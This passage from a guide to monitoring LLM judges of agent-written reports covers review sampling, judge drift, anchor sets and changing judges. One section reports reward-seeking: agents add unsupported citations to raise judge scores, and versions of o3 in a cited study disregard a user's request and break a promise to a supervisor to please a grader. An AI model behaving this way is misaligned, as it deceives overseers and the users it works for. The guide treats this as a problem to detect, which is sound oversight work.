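Suppose the team writes 250 reports a week and two reviewers have time for 40 reviews. These would take about 73 hours and cost $3,440, compared with $21,500 for reviewing every report. The company could divide them like this:

| Reviews | Which reports | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Random sample of all 250 | Estimate the pass rate and find unexpected errors |
| 15 | Passed reports with the highest stakes, then those with the highest risk | Stop bad reports before they reach a client |
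| 5 | Second blind review of reports from the random sample | Measure how often reviewers disagree |
| 5 | Good reports with a planted error | Measure how many errors reviewers miss |

The reviewers shouldn't know why they received each report, because they might look harder at one they know is suspicious. The estimate of the pass rate should include only the blind verdicts on the random sample.

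After four weeks, the company will have 60 random checks, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that occurs in 5% of reports. After 20 weeks it will have 300, enough for the same chance of seeing an error that occurs in 1% of reports. It can then also estimate the pass rate to within about 4.5 percentage points, if neither the team nor the judge has changed.

When a random check finds a false pass that the targeted checks would have missed, someone should look for the same mistake in other reports. For example, if the judge passed a report whose five sources all copied one press release, a program could search the remaining reports for sources with nearly identical text.

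With the judge in the example, this plan would still let many bad reports through. The judge passes about 175 reports a week, about 44 of them bad, and 15 targeted checks would find perhaps six of those. The company should decide in advance what rate of false passes it can accept. If the random checks show a higher rate, it should review every client report until it has a better judge.

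## Detecting changes in the judge over time

The company's judge has passed about 70% of each week's market reports since the spring, but this week it passed only 62%. The agents may have got worse, or clients may have sent harder requests. The provider may have altered the judge's model, or a colleague may have edited its prompt. People may also have changed their criteria, for example by deciding that every figure needs an independent source. A new criterion affects the estimate that the company corrects with new human labels, but it doesn't affect the judge's pass rate until somebody adds it to the prompt.

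Nobody can tell from the average alone which of these causes is responsible. If the judge's error rates hadn't changed, a pass rate of 62% would mean that the share of good reports had fallen from 55% to 41%. But the share could still be 55% if the judge had become stricter and now passed 87% of good reports instead of 95%, and 31% of bad ones instead of 39%. The mix of tasks could also explain the drop. If the judge passes 80% of reports on chargers and 50% of those on regulation, its overall pass rate falls from 70% to 62% when the share of charger reports falls from two thirds to 40%.

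The company can narrow down the cause by going back to old reports:

| What changed | Judge on new reports | Judge on old reports | People on new reports | People on old reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents or tasks | Changes | Same | Change | Same |
| Judge | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
| People's criteria | Same until the prompt changes | Same until the prompt changes | Change | Change |

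Judge drift is a change over time in how the judge scores the same work, so a team can detect it only by having the judge score old reports again. To tell whether a change in scores comes from the agents or the tasks, the team can give the current agents some of last spring's requests.

### What providers promise

Requesting a fixed version of the model prevents some judge drift. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID always refers to the same weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Some shorter names for older models point to the most recent dated version, so the model behind the name can change. A model with a fixed ID can still occasionally behave slightly differently, because Anthropic may update the software around it, such as its safety classifiers.

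Providers also retire fixed versions of their models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. On 30 September 2026 it announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and requests to that model have failed since 30 November. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised versions, but may give only about two weeks for previews. Its own schedule gives only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which shut down on 14 January 2027. GPT-4.1 mini, Im's main judge, shuts down the same day, which will make his test difficult to repeat.

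Providers can also remove settings that a judge relies on. In October 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary, from the latest version of its programming interface. A team that had set it to zero to keep verdicts steady can no longer do so in that version.

When a judge's model changes, it is hard to predict how its scoring will shift. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of essay-scoring judges. Strictness changed in all five comparisons, rising in some and falling in others, even within one model family. Agreement with human scores rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6.

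### Li's anchor method

Li designed a method for deciding whether a score fell because the product got worse or because the judge changed. A cheap judge scores every item, and a stronger one scores about 30% of them. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of scores, and a product alarm goes off if quality seems to have dropped. This alarm can also go off when the product is as good as before, if the strong judge has become stricter.

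Li therefore adds an anchor set, a group of fixed items with frozen human labels that the judge re-scores at intervals. The method works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, set aside some items that people have scored (200 in the main test). Never change these items or their labels.
2. Have the judge score every anchor and record the average gap between its scores and the human ones. The judge may be generous from the start, because the method looks only for changes in the gap.
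3. After every five new items, have the current judge re-score one anchor chosen at random.
4. Compare the new gap with the starting gap and update a running total of the evidence that the judge has changed.
5. Raise an anchor alarm when this total reaches a threshold.
6. Name the cause. If only one alarm goes off, it identifies the product or the judge. If both go off, blame the judge, unless the anchor alarm came much later than the product alarm. The longest delay allowed is the "guard window", which is a number of items.

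The anchors' text and human labels stay the same, so apart from random variation between runs, any change in their scores must come from the judge. If the writer agent starts inventing sources, for example, the anchor scores won't be affected, because the anchors still contain last spring's text. For an agentic judge, this is true only if the company also saves the filings and web pages that the judge opens, since a dead link could otherwise change a verdict.

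### Why repeated tests need special error control

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it, so running it on 20 separate weeks of data gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Li says it is common industry practice to repeat such a test on a rolling window every time a new score arrives, which allows far more than 20 chances for a false alarm.

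Li's method measures evidence like a gambler's winnings. For each quality criterion, one imaginary gambler bets that the judge has become stricter and another that it has become more lenient. Each starts with $1. Every new anchor score multiplies the first gambler's money by

1 + λ × (g₀ − g)

g is the new gap between the judge's score and the human label, and g₀ is the average starting gap, both rescaled from 0 to 1. The bet size, λ, depends only on earlier anchor scores. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals g₀ on average, so the game is fair. The chance of ever turning $1 into $100 in a fair game is at most 1%, however long the game lasts and however often someone checks the balance. With five criteria there are ten gamblers, so the chance that any of them ever reaches $100 is at most 10%.

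Suppose the judge becomes stricter and g falls from 0.55 to 0.45. If λ is 1, each anchor multiplies the money by 1.1, and it passes $100 after 49 anchors. At one anchor for every five reports, that would take about 245 reports, or roughly a week for the company.

### What the anchors detected

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items, with any change starting after the first 300. Some streams contained chatbot answers and others contained summaries.

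| What changed | Correct verdicts, chatbot answers | Correct verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Judge's model | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Judge's prompt, made stricter | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Product, made worse | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

On the chatbot answers, the common rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the anchors.

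The model change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored slightly more leniently. A more lenient judge can't set off an alarm for falling quality, so the method had little chance of wrongly attributing this change to the product. The stricter prompt was a harder test because it could set off both alarms. With a guard window of 50 items, the method was right in 91 of the 120 runs on chatbot answers. Widening the window to 300 items raised this to 110.

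In half of those 120 runs, the product had also got worse, and Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict. That is reasonable, because a changed judge's scores are poor evidence about the product, but a "judge" verdict doesn't rule out that the agents got worse too. To find out, the company would have to fix the judge and score the recent reports again.

Small changes take many anchors to detect. After the model change, the anchor alarm typically went off after about 500 chatbot answers, equivalent to two weeks of the company's reports. With 50 anchors and one re-score for every 20 items, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs.

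Monitoring cost about 0.64 times as much as running the strong judge on everything, or around 0.7 times as much with the wider guard window. The anchors accounted for only 0.20, and most of the rest went to scoring new items.

Li wrote this preprint alone and tested only short texts, not agents' deliverables. Verdicts on long market reports may vary more between runs, so the company could need more anchors. The method also pools all topics, so it might miss a judge that has become stricter only about regulation.

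At ten cents a verdict, the company could instead re-score all 200 labelled reports every week for $20. It would still have to allow for repeated testing, because a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm within a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per test reduces that chance to about 5%.

### A reported change in GPT-4o

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports that a change in a GPT-4o judge reversed a study's conclusion. An agent tried different ways of answering, GPT-4o compared the answers, and the agent then used the winning approaches more often. Liu measured whether habits from one kind of task affected the agent's habits on another. The effect was strong in all eight runs in May 2026 but exactly zero in all eight runs in June, even though the dated version of GPT-4o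 was the same.

Liu attributes the reversal to a silent update by OpenAI, but the evidence is weak. The requests went through a third-party gateway, and a rerun through a different gateway on 27 June showed the strong effect again. *EPC* (2026), a follow-up that turns the experiment into a standard protocol, warns that such results may reflect the gateway rather than the model. Under that protocol, a reply that isn't a clear choice leaves the agent's habits unchanged, so a gateway that returned unusable replies could also have produced eight zeros.

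If the company called the provider directly and saved the judge's raw replies with the model ID and date, it could check whether the judge had changed its verdicts or stopped returning usable ones.

### When agents adapt to the judge

A score can also become misleading even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose the company's developers try new prompts for the writer agent every week and keep whichever version the judge scores highest. Some of these prompts improve the reports, but others only raise the scores of bad reports, for example by leading the agent to add citations that don't support the claims.

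With invented numbers, six months of this might produce the following results:

| Measurement | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate on new reports | 70% | 80% |
| Judge's pass rate on the anchors | 70% | 70% |
| People's pass rate on new reports | 55% | 55% |

The judge still passes 95% of good reports, but it now passes 60% of bad ones instead of 39%. The anchors don't reveal this because they date from before the tuning and don't contain the new unsupported citations. Correcting the score with the old human labels doesn't help either. The error-rate formula would put the share of good reports at 72%, and plain prediction-powered inference at about 65%. Only human labels on new reports show that quality hasn't improved.

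Training can strengthen this tendency in the models themselves. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained data showing that a grader rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

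One transcript is only an anecdote, so the researchers also ran a controlled test. They trained one copy each of an early and a late version of the model on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents that said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise.

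| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents' claims about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. On a set of 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely, even on trivial choices such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, the results changed much less between versions.

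The increase was smaller and less certain on some tests, and all the versions came from one training run. Højmark and colleagues also didn't compare grader scores with human ratings over time. Their study gives a plausible reason for the scores and ratings to diverge, but it doesn't show how often they do.

Light tuning to a judge's feedback may do little harm. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had models revise research proposals over six rounds of feedback from a judge. They looked for gains specific to that judge and found no moderate or large ones. But months of weekly changes would involve many more rounds, and each round in the study started without memory of the earlier ones.

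The 15 random human reviews in the company's weekly plan would reveal a growing gap between the judge and people, but slowly. In the invented example, the gap grows from 15 to about 25 percentage points. An apparent change of that size could easily be chance in the 60 labels from four weeks, but it would more likely than not stand out in the 300 from 20 weeks. The company should therefore label an extra batch after any major change to its agents. It should also keep those labels from the developers who tune the prompts, or they may start tuning against the labels too.

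### Changing to a new judge

The provider will eventually retire the judge's model, and the company will have to replace it. A new prompt requires the same checks as a new model.

A new judge can differ from the old one in more than its strictness. Zhang and Yang compared adjacent versions of three open-weight models by having them score the same research proposals with the same prompts. The newer Qwen model was more lenient. The newer Gemma model was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, so most of the change didn't show in its average score. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed from one proposal to the next.

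They recommend a different response to each kind of change:

| What happens to the scores | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| They all shift by a similar amount | The average moves but the order stays the same | Convert between the old and new scales |
| Items change places | The order changes more than when one judge scores the same items twice | Re-score the work or keep the old judge |
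| The judge stops distinguishing | More than half of the scores are identical, or good and bad work score almost alike | Don't use the new judge |

About 200 calls on a set of anchors were enough to tell these apart. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the rules also gave sensible diagnoses for two later pairs of commercial models.

A conversion formula can correct the average score without correcting individual scores. For the Qwen and Gemma models, a straight-line formula explained less than 8% of the variation in how much each proposal's score changed. The company could use such a formula to adjust a monthly average, but not to decide whether a particular client's report would have passed.

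A small anchor set can also be a poor guide to how many verdicts will change with a new judge. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the pass-or-fail verdict changed for 12.5% of 48 anchors, but for 33% of a larger set of proposals.

The company could change judges like this:

1. Start as soon as the provider announces a retirement date, while the old judge still works.
2. Run both judges twice on the 200 anchors and on 500 recent reports. At ten cents a verdict, this costs $280. The repeat runs show how often each judge disagrees with itself.
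3. Compare both judges with people, using the anchors' labels and fresh blind labels on a random sample of recent reports. Reviewing reports on which the judges disagree helps explain the differences, but those reports shouldn't count as part of the random sample.
4. Check false passes and false fails separately, including any planted errors such as invented sources. Reject the new judge if it misses serious errors that the old one caught, even if its overall agreement with people is higher.
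5. Record a new starting gap for the anchors, and recalculate the correction and any confidence thresholds for escalating reports to people.
6. Have the new judge score stored reports from earlier months, and restate the past results on the new scale.

Without the last step, a change of judge can look like a change in quality. Suppose the company switches in November:

| Month | Old judge's pass rate | New judge's pass rate |
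|---|---|---|
| September | 70% | 61% |
| October | 72% | 63% |
| November | Not run | 66% |

A chart that joined the old judge's October figure to the new judge's November figure would show a fall from 72% to 66%, even though the new judge's figures for the two months show a rise from 63% to 66%. Re-scoring a random 1,000 stored reports would cost about $100. The company should keep the old figures next to the restated ones so that anyone who relied on the old ones can see what changed.

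The final check is to compare the corrected September estimates from the two judges. Both are estimates of the share of reports that people would pass, so they should be about the same. If they differ by more than their margins of error can explain, someone should find out why before shutting down the old judge.
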